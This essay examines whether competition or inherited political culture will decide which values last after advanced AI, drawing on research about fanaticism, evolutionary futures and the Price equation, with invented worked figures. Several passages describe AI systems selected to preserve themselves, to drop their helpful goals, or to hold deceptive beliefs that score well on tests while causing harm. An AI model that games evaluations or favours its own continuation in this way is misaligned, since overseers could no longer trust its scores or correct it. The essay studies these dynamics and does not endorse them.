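# Competition or inherited culture: what decides which values last after advanced AI

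## The question and the terms it uses

Researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence disagree about what will determine the values of the civilisation that comes after it. Some expect politics to decide, with the beliefs and loyalties of the people who build and govern the most powerful AI systems carrying over into those systems and the institutions around them, perhaps for a very long time. Others expect competition among states, firms and AI systems to favour some values and wear down the rest, whatever anyone believed at the start. The disagreement matters in practice because anyone who hopes to improve the distant future by changing people's convictions now needs some reason to think the change would last.

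The AI transition is the years in which AI systems come to do most of the economically and militarily important work. A haulage firm goes through a small version of it when software first plans the routes, later drives the lorries, and finally negotiates the contracts while the owner signs them. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Guive Assadi, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do almost all human labour more cheaply or more effectively than humans can. The arrival of AGI in this sense is a workable marker that the transition is nearly over.

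### The dispute

David Althaus and colleagues make the political case in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. They begin by distinguishing harm that someone intends from harm that nobody does. Old age, infection, accidents and hunger still kill far more people than violence does, but those deaths reveal almost nothing about what powerful people want. Better technology helps people prevent them, and deaths from infectious disease and starvation have fallen a great deal since 1800. A civilisation with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, could prevent so many of these deaths that most of the remaining harm would be intended. The terminal values of whoever controls the technology, the things they want for their own sake, would then decide most of what happens.

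Until now, a person has needed a state to do harm on the largest scale. Althaus and colleagues think that one fanatic, or a small group, could also do so without a state by commanding a superintelligent system that faithfully follows orders. They therefore count obedient AI among the dangers. Much AI safety research aims at intent alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its operator wants. An AI aligned in this sense with Stalin would help him get more of what he wanted.

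For historical evidence, Althaus and colleagues count mass killings since 1800. They find 116 events with more than 100,000 deaths each, about 266 million deaths in all, of which the ten worst account for 181 million. They judge fanaticism a major driver of eight of those ten. The exceptions are Leopold II's Congo, where greed was the main driver, and the First World War. The count deliberately leaves out accidental famines and epidemics, and it relies on classifications by people who say they are not historians. It is still decent evidence that fanatics in power kill on a scale few others match, but it gives no evidence on whether fanatical values would survive thousands of years of rivalry.

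A sceptic can accept every step of the argument about AI's power and still doubt that present-day beliefs will matter for long, because actors with AI will compete, and competition will favour some values over others wherever they came from. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* gives a simple version of this worry. Power wins competitions, and power is different from goodness, so an actor may be more likely to win each time it trades some goodness for power. The reasoning applies to a fanatic's values as much as to a liberal's. A regime that spends a tenth of its income on temples, or on prisons for heretics, has less left for factories and weapons than an equally rich rival that spends nothing on them.

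In *When does competition lead to recognisable values?* (2025), Beren Millidge describes the extreme case, in which trillions of AI systems copy themselves until they compete at the edge of subsistence. They lose whatever values their makers gave them, until all of them pursue only resources and reproduction. Millidge presents this case to dispute it. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for the wider class of outcomes, in which competition pushes the future in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

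### Values and how they spread

Terminal values are what an actor wants for its own sake, and instrumental values are what it wants as a means to something else. A man who works overtime to pay for his daughter's piano lessons wants the overtime instrumentally and her happiness terminally. AI systems can have goals of both kinds. Anthony DiGiovanni points out in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* that a capable system with terminal goals would have a strong incentive to keep them fixed, because it judges every plan by its current goals, including a plan to change those goals or build a successor without them.

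Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from what those values are about. When parents hire a security guard to watch over their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what those values are about. Today one person often fills all three roles, as when someone works for their own living. After the AI transition the roles could be entirely separate, with AI systems doing the work and human wishes still directing it. Carlsmith thinks human labour will be hopelessly uncompetitive in the long run, but that does not settle whether human values will be too, which is the question in dispute.

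Political culture is a society's widely shared beliefs, loyalties and norms about power, enemies and compromise. It includes, for example, norms about whether neighbours who support rival parties still help each other or stop speaking. A political culture contains both terminal and instrumental values, and the AI transition could affect them very differently. People who value a free press only because it exposes incompetent officials may lose interest in it once AI systems find the incompetence faster, but people who value it for its own sake would not have that reason to give it up.

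The two remaining terms come from the study of cultural evolution. In this field, culture means any information that people learn from one another, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cultural Evolution* treats that learning as inheritance. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2009) counts desires and values among the traits that people pass on, often with changes. In an example from the Cultural Evolution Society's *What is cultural evolution?*, some English speakers say "chid" for the past tense of "chide" and others say "chided". Each speaker copies the form they hear, and if "chided" is easier to remember, it gradually takes over.

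In the dispute over AI, selection means that a value becomes more or less common because the people, states or AI systems that hold it gain or lose resources, territory or numbers. This differs from how a word form like "chided" spreads, which is by being easy to remember. Suppose one of two restaurants on a street closes early every evening so its owner can eat with the family. Rents rise, the owner sells, and a chain that never closes takes over the site. Nobody has changed their mind about family dinners, but the street now has fewer owners who put them first.

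Cultural inheritance is the passing of values from one generation, institution or system to the next by teaching, imitation, law or design. For example, a child who grows up taking off her shoes at the door may later make her own children do it, even in a country where nobody else does. Design is the newest of these channels. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that after AGI most new minds will probably be artificial, so their makers can choose their preferences directly, whereas human parents can only try to persuade their children. If he is right, values could be passed on far more faithfully than they ever have been between human generations, perhaps to the point of value lock-in, an event after which powerful actors can hold only a much smaller range of values than before.

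Selection and inheritance always work together. Selection would have no lasting effect if the winners' successors did not resemble them, and inheritance alone would preserve the original mix of values, apart from copying errors. The two camps disagree about the relative strength of selection and inheritance, which depends on how large an advantage some values give and on how faithfully, and for how long, people and AI systems can pass on values that give none.

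### What makes an ideology fanatical

Althaus and colleagues define ideological fanaticism by three features that reinforce one another. First, fanatics are absolutely certain of their beliefs about both fact and morality. They treat some authority as infallible, as Rudolf Hess did when he declared that "the Führer is always right", and they regard doubt as wicked. Second, they divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them". The group they consider evil tends to grow, as when Stalin executed Trotskyists and ISIS murdered Muslims for insufficient piety. Third, they are willing to use any means, including mass murder.

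The worst results require certainty, hatred and willingness to use violence, all at a high level. Althaus and colleagues imagine a "Bayesian Nazi", who holds Nazi beliefs but adjusts them to the evidence, and whom a good argument might therefore convert. Someone who is certain and willing to use violence but hates nobody lacks a motive for mass harm, and someone who hates but will not use violence does little damage. Each feature comes in degrees, so any count of such people depends on where one draws the line. Althaus and colleagues estimate 500 million to 1 billion people, roughly 6 to 12 per cent of the world, using support for ideological violence as their main measure. They stress that the estimate is rough, since it comes mostly from what people tell pollsters.

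Strong moral conviction is different. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, sought allies across racial lines and opposed violence, so he meets none of the three criteria. A campaign against conviction itself would have had to oppose him.

Fanaticism also differs from totalitarianism, which is a political system rather than a mindset. Hitler displayed all three features of fanaticism in *Mein Kampf*, years before he took office. Althaus and colleagues argue that fanatics create totalitarian states more than the reverse. They focus on the mindset for that reason, and because a fanatic with a powerful enough AI might not need a state.

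### Suffering that people want and suffering that nobody wants

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of suffering far greater in scale than any that has existed so far. In *A typology of s-risks*, Tobias Baumann (2018) sets the threshold several orders of magnitude above present suffering. Even factory farming falls below it, although DiGiovanni estimates that people killed about 70 billion land animals a year for meat by 2020. Suffering could conceivably exceed the threshold if civilisation spreads through space, or if it runs vast populations of digital minds that can suffer. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer.

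Baumann calls an s-risk agential when somebody actively wants the suffering, out of sadism, hatred or a desire for retribution. Fanaticism bears most directly on these cases. To estimate how many people hold such wishes, Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. One question was whether, if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. They counted only respondents who agreed, who also chose "forever" as the time that the most evil people should spend in unbearable pain, and who thought at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. Those respondents made up 11 to 14 per cent in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

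These are poor estimates of what anyone would do, because the analysis excludes about two thirds of the sample, online panels do not represent whole countries, many respondents contradicted themselves from one question to the next, and ticking "forever" had no consequences for respondents. Wanting hell correlates moderately, at 0.26 to 0.37, with several of the survey's items on fanatical attitudes. Still, the survey makes it hard to believe that only a handful of sadists have the wish.

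Suffering can also arise without any such wish. Baumann calls an s-risk incidental when the suffering is a by-product of an efficient way to get something else. His example is factory farming, where consumers want cheap meat and the cheapest way to produce it makes animals miserable. The Center for Reducing Suffering makes the general point that people tend to adopt the most economically efficient solution whether or not it involves a great deal of suffering. Some of those responsible are indifferent. Others would prefer a painless method but will not pay for it, and competition adds to the pressure, because a farmer who pays for more space per hen has to charge more for eggs than one who does not. Baumann's future example is AI systems that learn faster from negative reward signals. If sufficiently advanced systems of that kind can suffer, a firm that spares them falls behind its competitors.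 Carlsmith describes the general pattern as competition that leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative, with an arms race as the standard example.

Selection might weed out a taste for punishing heretics if the punishment uses up a lot of resources, but it would not remove suffering that helps those who inflict it to compete. A fanatical regime could also do enormous damage without winning. Althaus and colleagues think that fanatics with only 1 per cent of the accessible universe could still cause astronomical suffering, so it matters which values survive in a small part of it as well as which ones become dominant.

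### Three possible answers

Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), complains that MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* mixes up two different ways in which values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and forbid deviation, or decentralised competition might, in a stable universe, make the fittest values the most common. Separating these processes allows three answers to the dispute, since values could stop changing through takeover, through competition, or through one followed by the other.

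Competition may decide which values last. If so, the values of the far future depend on what helps their holders grow, defend themselves and multiply, and the political culture of the AI transition matters for only some generations. Reducing fanaticism would still be worth doing because it would save lives in the meantime, but the argument that it would also improve the long-run future would fail.

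Inheritance may instead decide which values last, if the actors who come through the AI transition pass on their values so faithfully that the advantages of rival values have little cumulative effect. This could happen without a single ruler, because several powers could each keep their own values behind borders that nobody can breach. A fanatical state that entered such a world with a small territory might keep that territory indefinitely.

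The remaining possibility is that competition decides until something stops it, and inheritance decides afterwards. Assadi names three things that could stop it: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or defences so good that local authorities can ignore their rivals. If competition stops during the AI transition or soon after, the values that persist will be close to ones people hold now, but after centuries of rivalry, as Assadi notes, competition will already have changed what whoever is choosing wants. How it stops also matters. Hanson expects values to converge much faster if people empower central bodies to regulate competition, and fanatics have as good a reason as anyone to want control of such a body.

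## The argument that competition will decide

The sceptic's case against caring about present-day fanaticism rests on four premises.

1. Rivalry continues. After the AI transition, many states, firms or AI systems still compete for territory, wealth and resources, and nothing stops them.
2. Some values are a handicap. An actor that spends on what it cares about for its own sake grows more slowly, or defends itself less well, than a rival that spends everything on growth and power.
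3. Competition has time to finish. Conditions stay steady for long enough that small advantages add up, until those with costly values have lost almost everything or given the values up.
4. The starting point washes out. The same values win whatever mix of beliefs people held when the AI transition began.

Conclusion: the amount of fanaticism in politics today makes no difference to which values last, and reducing it improves only the near future.

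Premise 4 is easy to miss because it sounds like a restatement of the others. Even when competition is fierce, the result can depend on history. Driving on the wrong side of the road goes badly in every country, but which side is wrong depends on what people settled on long ago. If political cultures work like that, selection would keep whichever one got established first, and the politics of the AI transition would matter a great deal.

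### How farming spread without anyone choosing it

Much of the support for the argument comes from Assadi's work on evolutionary futures, the unchosen results of competition. He counts a future as evolutionary only if it differs greatly and lastingly from what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition began, had they been able to choose. A compromise that leaves everyone a little unhappy does not qualify if those actors might have agreed to it beforehand. Neither does a society with competing shops and politicians if somebody set up its markets and elections for a purpose. Assadi leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad.

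In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi explains why the comparison has to look at the preferences people held beforehand. People in almost any future will probably find it reasonable, since many arrangements work better when the people in them approve. For example, if competition produces workers who love overtime, they will not complain about it.

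His historical example is farming. Farming produces more food than hunting and gathering on the same land, so farming societies could support more people. When growing populations brought the two groups into conflict over territory, the farmers tended to win, and the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than the foragers whose land they took. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi answers that it was not really a mistake, because nobody made the decision. Stone Age people could not coordinate across the world, and each community that took up farming may have been doing the sensible thing given what its neighbours were doing.

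This is good but not conclusive support for premise 2. Nobody left a record of what the foragers wanted, and Assadi offers competition between communities only as a plausible reading of the evidence. The example also concerns how people got food, and a family that started planting grain to avoid losing its land could still love its children and fear its gods as before. Farming is good evidence that competition can make people live in ways that are bad for them, but much weaker evidence that it changes what they want.

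Assadi describes two routes by which competition might settle the far future. In one, competition reaches an equilibrium that nothing disturbs. Farming societies displaced foragers, but the Industrial Revolution then transformed farming societies, because new technology changed which practices succeeded. If technology one day stops advancing, the practices that win then could go on winning indefinitely.

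Along the other route, competition changes the actors' values. Digital minds may come to make most decisions, and because they would be easy to copy and edit, the versions that did their jobs best would multiply. Assadi suggests that these versions might concentrate better, enjoy work more or be more afraid of underperforming, and that they might shed goals that no longer helped them, as whales lost their feet. He expects similar pressure on settlers spreading through space, where those who use resources only for further settlement would gradually outcompete the rest. Carlsmith calls such values locust-like. Latecomers could not easily catch up with the first settlers, because nothing travels faster than light.

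A later agreement to stop competing could restore much more along the equilibrium route, because actors who had kept their old values under pressure could act on them again once it ended.

### Military and economic competition as a filter

Farming took thousands of years to spread. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, offers a more general mechanism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinists emphasise how technology shapes society, while their opponents emphasise how people shape technology. Dafoe thinks both can be right at different scales. People argue, lobby and choose within a single laboratory or decade, but military and economic competition limits which of those choices can last across many societies and long periods. He calls this theory military–economic adaptationism.

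If a king bans railways because they spoil the countryside, his subjects may be delighted, but a neighbour with railways can move an army to the border in two days while his own takes two weeks. He has to build railways or lose the province. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe describes the same choice in general terms, saying that the other groups either adopt the new advantage or lose their resources to the group that has it. This process is quick because groups can change what they do without anyone having to die out. A single frightening war, or the prospect of one, may be enough to persuade the king.

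*Technological Change and the International System* gives the idea some statistical support. It uses more than 90,000 observations of how fast countries took up twenty key technologies between 1820 and 2009, and its results favour the view that rivalry among states speeds adoption. But a state can adopt a rival's technology without adopting its aims. The king who builds railways to save his province still loves the countryside, and he may tear up the tracks if his borders become safe. So Dafoe's mechanism gives us strong reason to think that competition decides what societies must do. To reach premise 2, the sceptic must add that societies cannot do it while keeping their own ends.

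### Losing consciousness and leisure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) gives reasons in *The Future of Human Evolution* to think they might not be able to. He describes two ways in which a rich and technologically advanced civilisation could lose nearly everything its founders cared about. Both involve uploads, human minds copied into computers.

In one of them, uploads start to outsource their mental work. An upload that does its own arithmetic is less efficient than one that rents a specialist arithmetic module, and the same goes for language and, eventually, for decisions about its own life. Some uploads prefer to do things for themselves, but over time the others outcompete them. Bostrom worries that the most efficient arrangement of modules may not be conscious, in which case the civilisation would have enormous wealth and nobody to benefit from it.

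In the other scenario, minds stay conscious but no longer have any fun. People enjoy jokes, music, sport and friendship because these tastes were useful to their ancestors, but they may not stay useful. The fittest workers of the future might do nothing but repetitive labour to make tiny improvements in some measure of output.

Play might survive as a way of showing off. An extravagant tail shows that a peacock is healthy enough to support it, and people throw parties and write poems partly for similar reasons. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve much play. Many displays exist to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need because they would reproduce by copying. Auditors could inspect minds directly instead of relying on displays, much as lenders check bank statements rather than watches. Some displays are also pure waste, such as the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American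 Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

He also thinks people could not avoid creating these ruthless competitors, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times over and give up leisure to do it, and their copies would spread. One country could not protect itself by taxing outsourcing and subsidising enjoyment, since rivals that did neither would outgrow it. Its leaders might see this coming and drop the policy before losing any ground. This bears on premise 3, because actors who respond to the threat of being outcompeted can bring about the effects of selection long before selection itself has had time to work.

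Bostrom argues against confidence that evolution leads somewhere good, but he does not predict either outcome. He says there is no strong reason for or against assuming that the bad course is the default. The sceptic needs a much stronger claim than this. Conscious minds might turn out to be inefficient, but nobody has shown that they will.

Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for this possible catastrophe. Assadi explains it through Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, which covers any outcome that destroys intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. Under that definition, a future can have some value and still count as a catastrophe if it falls dramatically short of what was possible. Assadi thinks this is plausible because being good at winning is different from being good, and it would be strange if the two matched perfectly.

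Fanatical values may erode along with humane ones, which is the sceptic's one comfort in this account. Those who want to stop the competition can take little comfort from it because, as Assadi points out, the less influence decision-makers have over history, the less reason there is to think that good decisions could prevent value erosion.

### Why abundance hides selection

Life in rich countries today doesn't look much like this. People have few children, collect vinyl records and vote for policies that cost them money, and they seem to do fine. The economist Robin Hanson explains why in *This is the Dream Time* (2009). Income per person has been rising because output has grown faster than population, and this wealth lets people act on false beliefs, or on values that do nothing for their survival, and still live long and happily. Hanson calls this unusual period the dream time. On *Hear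 This Idea*, Assadi gives the example of a subsistence fisherman, who will not last if he is wrong about where the fish are, whereas Assadi's opinion about a rebellion in Russia has very little to do with his evolutionary fitness.

Hanson expects the cushion to disappear. If income doubled only once a century, then after a million years it would have grown by a factor of 1 followed by about 3,000 zeros. The number of atoms in the galaxy is 1 followed by about 70 zeros. Income growth must therefore slow eventually, while population can catch up. Most families in rich countries are small, but Hanson points to groups such as the Hutterites that grow much faster. Unless strong central controls prevent it, he thinks such groups will outgrow the economy and bring income back to near subsistence. He adds that people at that income will be basically happy. Uploads could make this happen much faster.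 Bostrom thinks their population could double in days or less, which no economy could match.

The calculation about income is convincing. The claim about population is weaker, because children in large families may grow up to want small ones. Assadi finds the subsistence argument reasonable, but in the Hear This Idea interview he calls the question open and recommends a paper that argues the other side, *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. The objection about family size would not apply to digital minds that can be copied, if they exist and nobody limits the copying.

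Hanson later found gaps in his own account. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written as the essay's fifteenth anniversary approached, he says he had noticed the fall in selection pressure and in cultural variety but missed that cultures were also changing faster from within. He also says he had not thought much about how hard and painful it might be to bring selection back.

### Replies, and the premises they attack

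Modern states keep many practices that seem to harm them. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict civilian nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. The result is more pollution, lost working hours and healthcare spending. Yet these countries are doing fine and no competitor has driven them out, which counts against premise 2. The sceptic can answer that we live in a "dream time", in which rich countries can bear such harms for now. A harmful practice also doesn't put a country at a disadvantage when most of its rivals share it. Still, the example shows that such practices can survive for generations when everyone is rich, so the sceptic has to rely on a forecast that abundance will end.

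Constitutions and religions cast doubt on premise 4. Some have lasted for centuries or longer, though they were not obviously the most competitive option, and their content depended on decisions by particular people at particular times. John Adams wrote in 1787 that America's new institutions would not wholly wear out for thousands of years, and that if they began wrongly, they would never return to the right path except by accident. Assadi accepts that constitutions and religions can last, but doubts that they would under harsher conditions.

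It is also hard to know which traditions put a group at a disadvantage. In the Hear This Idea interview he mentions hunters in Canada who used oracle bones to decide where to look for caribou. This apparent superstition made their movements random, so the caribou could not learn to avoid favourite hunting grounds. A religion may have lasted two thousand years because it helped its followers, in which case it is evidence for selection.

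Hanson's later forecast strengthens this reply, perhaps more than he intended. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he thinks present civilisation will probably fall and be replaced by others, such as ones built by descendants of the Amish and the Haredim. These are religious communities that work hard to pass on a distinctive way of life. If their descendants inherit the world, competition will have determined the winners, but the winners' values will come from a religious culture that exists now. Premise 4 would then be false even though premises 1 to 3 were true.

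Fast technological change is a problem for premise 3. People complain that generals always fight the last war, which Assadi notes makes sense only if the next war is very different. When conditions change that quickly, an institution that suits one level of technology has no time to spread everywhere before the next level arrives. He therefore grants that choice and imitation seem to shape the modern world more than selection does, but he replies that the rapid change may not last. There is probably a minimum amount of energy needed to cool a room or grow a meal, and as methods approach such limits, there is less left to discover.

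That answer is a large concession, because it puts the decisive period of selection after technology has slowed, and a lot could happen before then. AI might speed up technological change, which would weaken selection on institutions for a while. It might also produce digital minds that copy themselves in days, which would make selection on minds much stronger. Premise 3 depends on which effect would be larger, and that is unclear.

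Bostrom raises another difficulty, about his own scenarios. When two species compete for the same niche, ecologists expect the less efficient one to die out. But intelligent agents can form alliances, and advanced ones might be able to commit to them permanently and prove that they had done so. If war came, rival coalitions would compete for the support of anyone still uncommitted. Some less efficient agents would make good bargains with the eventual winners, permanently guaranteeing their own security. Efficiency would help decide which coalition won, but its membership would depend on bargaining and timing. A fanatical movement might get such a deal as easily as a tolerant one, so this reply, like the one about religions, is an objection to premise 4.

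Bostrom also distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". A group may lose everything and disappear, or it may keep its numbers while its share of the world's wealth continues to shrink. He doubts that a group of the second kind could hold off its rivals forever. But if it could, the sceptic's conclusion would be doubtful even if all four premises were granted in their weaker form, because fanatics with a small share could still do the harm that Althaus and colleagues describe in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. To make fanaticism irrelevant, competition has to eliminate fanatics altogether or change what they want.

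The clearest way for present politics to matter is to make premise 1 false. Each of Assadi's three exits from competition (a world government, strong coordination and strong defences) would do this, and governments would have to build at least the first two. Hanson himself expects his distant descendants to remember the dream time as the age when history depended on a few crucial choices about coordination. He thinks the delusions of the age may influence those choices, and that the results could be wonderful or horrible and permanently change what later generations can do. Governments certain that their rivals are evil would find it much harder to agree to limit competition, so the fanaticism of this period could help decide whether the sceptic's argument ever applies.

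## A simple model of selection against inheritance

The sceptic's argument holds only if a value handicaps its holders enough, and competition lasts long enough, for the value to disappear. A simple equation from evolutionary biology, with a few invented numbers, shows when competition would wear a value away and when the value would survive.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits the change in any population into two parts. One part comes from some members leaving more successors than others, and the other comes from successors differing from the members they came from.

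$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

To apply it to fanaticism, imagine the world's resources as a thousand equal units, such as farms or data centres of the same worth.

- *z* is 1 for a unit that fanatics control and 0 for any other unit. Its average, *z̄*, is the fanatics' share of the world's resources, and Δ*z̄* is the change in that share over one period.
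- *w* is a unit's fitness, meaning the number of units it has turned into by the end of the period. A unit that grows by 5 per cent has a *w* of 1.05. The average over all units is *w̄*.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and fanaticism: the average of *w* times *z*, minus the average of *w* times the average of *z*. It is negative if the fanatics' units grow more slowly than the rest.
- Δ*z* is the difference between a unit and its successors. It is 1 if the holders convert to fanaticism, −1 if they abandon it and 0 if they stay as they were.
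- E(*w*Δ*z*) is the average of *w* times Δ*z*, so a conversion counts for more in a unit that is growing fast.

Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* is the selection term, and E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄* is the transmission term. Conquest counts as selection because the conqueror's holdings grow while the loser's shrink. Conversion counts as transmission because the holders keep their resources but change their values.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, rewrites the covariance as a slope multiplied by a variance. The slope measures how much fitness changes as the trait increases, and the variance measures how much the members differ in the trait. If either is zero, there is no selection. Gardner stresses that the equation follows from definitions alone, so it cannot forecast anything by itself. Critics have compared it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team, and Gardner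 replies that a child learning football needs to know exactly that. A forecast also requires rates of growth and conversion, and the assumption that they last.

### A handicap that does not remove a value

Suppose fanatics hold 100 of the 1,000 units and grow by 2 per cent a period, while everyone else grows by 5 per cent. After one period the fanatics have 102 units and the others have 945, for a total of 1,047. The fanatics' share has fallen from 10 per cent to about 9.74 per cent. In the equation, the covariance is 0.102 − 1.047 × 0.1, or −0.0027, and dividing by 1.047 gives a loss of 0.26 percentage points. If nothing else happens, the fanatics' share will fall to 1 per cent after about 83 periods.

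Now suppose that in each period the holders of 0.5 per cent of the others' resources become fanatics. This moves 4.7 of the 945 units, so the transmission term is 4.7/1,047, or 0.45 percentage points. The fanatics' share therefore rises to about 10.19 per cent, even though their existing resources still grow more slowly than everybody else's.

The fanatics' share, *p*, settles near 17.5 per cent. In each period, selection removes 0.03 × *p*(1 − *p*) and conversion adds 0.00525 × (1 − *p*), before dividing both by *w̄*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.00525/0.03, or 0.175. Selection is weak against a rare value because there is little of it to remove. At a share of 1 per cent, the fanatics would lose only about 0.03 points a period to selection and gain about 0.52 points from conversion.

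The same result appears in population genetics for harmful mutations. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank 2011) gives the classic formula, in which a harmful gene variant settles at a frequency of μ/*s*. Here μ is the rate at which mutation creates new copies, and *s* is the proportion by which the variant reduces reproduction. In the example, conversion corresponds to mutation, and the fanatics' handicap, *s*, is 0.03/1.05, or about 2.9 per cent. Dividing the conversion rate of 0.5 per cent by this handicap gives 17.5 per cent again. If conversion ran at more than 2.9 per cent a period, the fanatics' share would rise to 100 per cent despite their slower growth.

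Conversion out of fanaticism also matters. If 2 per cent of the fanatics' resources pass to the others in each period, perhaps because some of their children leave, the fanatics' share stays almost exactly at 10 per cent. Even under steady competition, then, a deradicalisation programme could make a permanent difference if it kept going. The sceptic can dismiss this only if conversion is negligible, and nothing in the equation implies that it is.

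Conversion can overcome even strong selection in the opposite direction. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Singers with complicated songs had more prestige and attracted more pupils, so selection favoured complexity. But the pupils forgot the surprising parts and filled the gaps with something more obvious, so the songs became steadily simpler. Nettle concludes that a trait's spread does not show that selection favoured it. By the same reasoning, an ideology's conquest of half a continent does not show that it made its followers strong.

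Nettle also doubts that culture is really inherited. People argue with each other, change their minds and change them back, so it is often unclear who passed what to whom. A populist policy may sound appealing at first but fail to hold up under sustained argument, so whether it spreads depends on how much of a society's discussion is argument rather than sound bites. This is a fair objection to treating 0.5 per cent as fixed. It matters less for the selection term in the example, because that term counts resources, which are easier to measure than influence.

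### How long selection takes

Without conversion, the time a value takes to spread depends on its starting and target shares and on its selection advantage *s*, the growth rate of the group that holds it minus that of the group that doesn't. The odds are the ratio of the first group's resources to the second's. If each group grows at a steady rate, the odds grow by a factor of e^(*st*) over *t* years. A value whose holders have 1 per cent of resources has odds of 1 to 99. To reach half, it needs odds of 1 to 1, so e^(*st*) must equal 99. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so this takes about 4.6/*s* years. A value with a disadvantage of *s* falls from half to 1 per cent in the same time.

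| Starting share | Years to reach half, *s* = 0.1% a year | *s* = 1% a year | *s* = 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2,200 | 220 | 22 |
| 1 per cent | 4,600 | 460 | 46 |
| One in a million | 13,800 | 1,380 | 138 |

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, obtain a similar result for populations that suffer random shocks. The average time the favoured type takes to overtake another type is at least the logarithm of its initial disadvantage divided by its growth advantage.

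The starting share matters much less than the advantage. Ten times the advantage cuts the time to reach half to a tenth, while starting from one in a million instead of one in a hundred only triples it. This supports the sceptic, because an advantage that lasts eventually overwhelms any starting point. But the delay can be long by human standards. Suppose fanaticism gave an advantage of 1 per cent a year. Cutting the fanatics' share from 10 per cent to 1 per cent before the competition began would delay their reaching half by about 240 years. With an advantage of 10 per cent, the delay would be only 24 years.

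### Faster growth after AI

The overall growth rate does not appear in the formula. A power growing by 30 per cent a year overtakes one growing by 29 per cent no faster than a power growing by 3 per cent overtakes one growing by 2 per cent. Faster growth speeds up selection only if it also widens the gap between growth rates, and there is reason to expect it would.

Suppose wealth earns 15 per cent a year. One power reinvests 20 per cent of what it earns, and another spends a little more on temples and reinvests 18 per cent. With continuous compounding, they grow by 3 and 2.7 per cent a year. At those rates, the first power would need about 1,500 years to go from 1 per cent of their combined wealth to half. If AI multiplied the return by ten, the growth rates would be 30 and 27 per cent, and it would need about 150 years. The second power spends the same share of its income on temples in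 both cases, but the income each power reinvests earns ten times as much.

But growth that fast would reach physical limits sooner, and each power's final share depends on how much growth there is in total. Suppose the thriftier power expands a millionfold before growth stops. A rival that grows nine tenths as fast expands about 250,000-fold over the same period. If the rival started with 10 per cent of the combined wealth, it ends with about 2.7 per cent, whether this takes ten years or ten thousand. That is still above the 1 per cent that worries Althaus and colleagues. Competition could continue after growth had stopped, through war or trade over a fixed stock of resources.

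Selection may also act on AI systems themselves, favouring those that are cheaper, more accurate or better at preserving themselves, according to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). AI systems could also go through many generations during one human generation. Lo and Zhao consider AI systems that give up some of their resources to help humans and get no special support in return. If helping reduces their growth by 5 per cent in each AI generation, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls to about a thirteenth of its starting value in that time.

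Selection was much slower in the simulations of AI populations that humans had first controlled and then released. After release, humans still rewarded helpfulness to some degree. The populations typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, to get close to the mix that selection favoured. Rapid copying speeds up selection, but small advantages can still take a very long time to change a population.

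AI could also change which values are a handicap. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of technology useful for blackmail, which would favour reckless and callous groups because a group that values many lives, including its own, cannot credibly threaten to destroy them.

### Neutral values and luck

Some values make no difference to how their holders compete. Two states might work, save, invent and fight in the same way while one prays facing east and the other facing west. Then *s* is zero, and the formula gives an infinite time. Biologists call such traits neutral. A terminal value can also be neutral if its holder puts off acting on it until the competition is over. If Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is right, holders of any value could do this, because any strategy for gaining long-run influence is equally open to actors with other values.

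Neutral values can still spread by being bundled with something useful. The covariance in the Price equation includes any association between a value and success, whether or not the value caused the success. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates populations of AI models whose beliefs each have a test score and a separate true value to the world. Only the test score affects which models get copied. When scores were unrelated to true value, the surviving beliefs were worth about zero on average, and the result varied a good deal from run to run. When the two matched perfectly, no deceptive beliefs (those that scored well but did harm) survived. In another version, 10 per cent of the starting beliefs came from a deceptive group, and about 32 per cent of the beliefs left at the end were deceptive. They spread because they did well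 on the test, and the harm gave them no advantage. These are toy models, but fanaticism could spread in the same way in a state that happens to have the best chip factories.

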